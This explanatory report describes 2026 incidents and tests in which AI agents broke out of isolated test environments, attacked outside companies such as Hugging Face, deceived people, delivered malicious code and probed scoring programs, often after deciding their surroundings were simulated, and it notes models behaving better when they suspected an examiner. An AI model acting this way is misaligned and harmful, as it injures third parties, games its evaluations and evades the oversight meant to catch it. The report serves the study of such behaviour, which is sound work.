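Some AI systems that attacked outsiders in 2026 had not mistaken the real world for a simulation. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and then broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. This disclosure prompted Anthropic's search. METR investigated the incident and published its findings in August. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to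 be isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and 700 took part in the attack. METR concluded that the agents were trying to find out how the test's scoring program worked.

An agent that breaks out of its test environment to learn how its work is scored may fully understand that it is affecting something outside. An experiment by Anthropic also suggests that the attack on Hugging Face had a different cause from Anthropic's own incidents. In a simplified simulation of the attack, none of Anthropic's ordinary models attacked the imitation Hugging Face, but a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that it had deliberately trained to exploit flaws in scoring did so in 38% of runs.

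UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) groups a Meta incident with the other three, citing a Reuters report from August that a Meta model had hacked another company during testing. The cases are grouped because the models went beyond the exercise they had been set, which doesn't show whether each model thought it was attacking real or simulated computers.

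### Tests in which the belief is true

A few real incidents cannot show how often models behave this way, so Anthropic built simulated exercises that could be solved only by going outside the permitted systems. It ran them 150 times and counted the runs in which a model did something severely harmful, such as deceiving a person or breaking into a third party's system. Mythos 5 did so in 82% of runs, Claude Opus 5 in 31% and Claude Mythos 5.1 in 33%.

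In every harmful run, the model thought something about the situation was fake. Mythos 5 treated the whole environment as simulated in 76% of its harmful runs. In the other 24%, it accepted that the computers were real but decided that the people were bots or actors. The two newer models did harm only after calling the environment a simulation.

The test environment was in fact a simulation, so a model that reliably tells replicas from real systems and attacks only replicas would behave the same way in it as a model that calls everything a replica and always attacks. Only the second model would be dangerous on the real internet. The newer models' rates of 31% and 33% could therefore come from biased reasoning or from correct detection of an imperfect simulation. The rates are also probably too high as estimates for ordinary use, because the AI that ran the exercises was trying to provoke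 bad behaviour.

Anthropic's reruns of the real incidents avoid part of this problem, because the evidence in those transcripts came from the real internet. At the point where Mythos 5 had committed to publishing its package, Opus 5 held back in all of its reruns, Mythos 5.1 in about 85%, and Mythos 5 in about 23%. But at the point where the internal model had turned to neighbouring machines, Opus 5 almost never held back, and Mythos 5.1 did about three quarters of the time. These tests covered only the model's next turn, after a long series of actions that another model had chosen.

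In UK AISI's simulated tests, Järviniemi and colleagues ran eight models through 100 invented scenarios and recorded how often each tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. Mythos 5 did so in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Opus 5 in 1% and Mythos 5.1 in 0.3%. Mythos 5 suggested in only 2% of runs that someone was testing its alignment. The newer Claude models suspected this much more often, and may have behaved well because they expected an examiner to disapprove. GPT-6 Astra usually wrote that the results it was receiving were fabricated, so its rate might be lower on the real internet.

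Järviniemi and colleagues recommend counting harmful behaviour in tests as important evidence of misalignment even when the model says it is in a simulation. They point out that some models also say this during real use.
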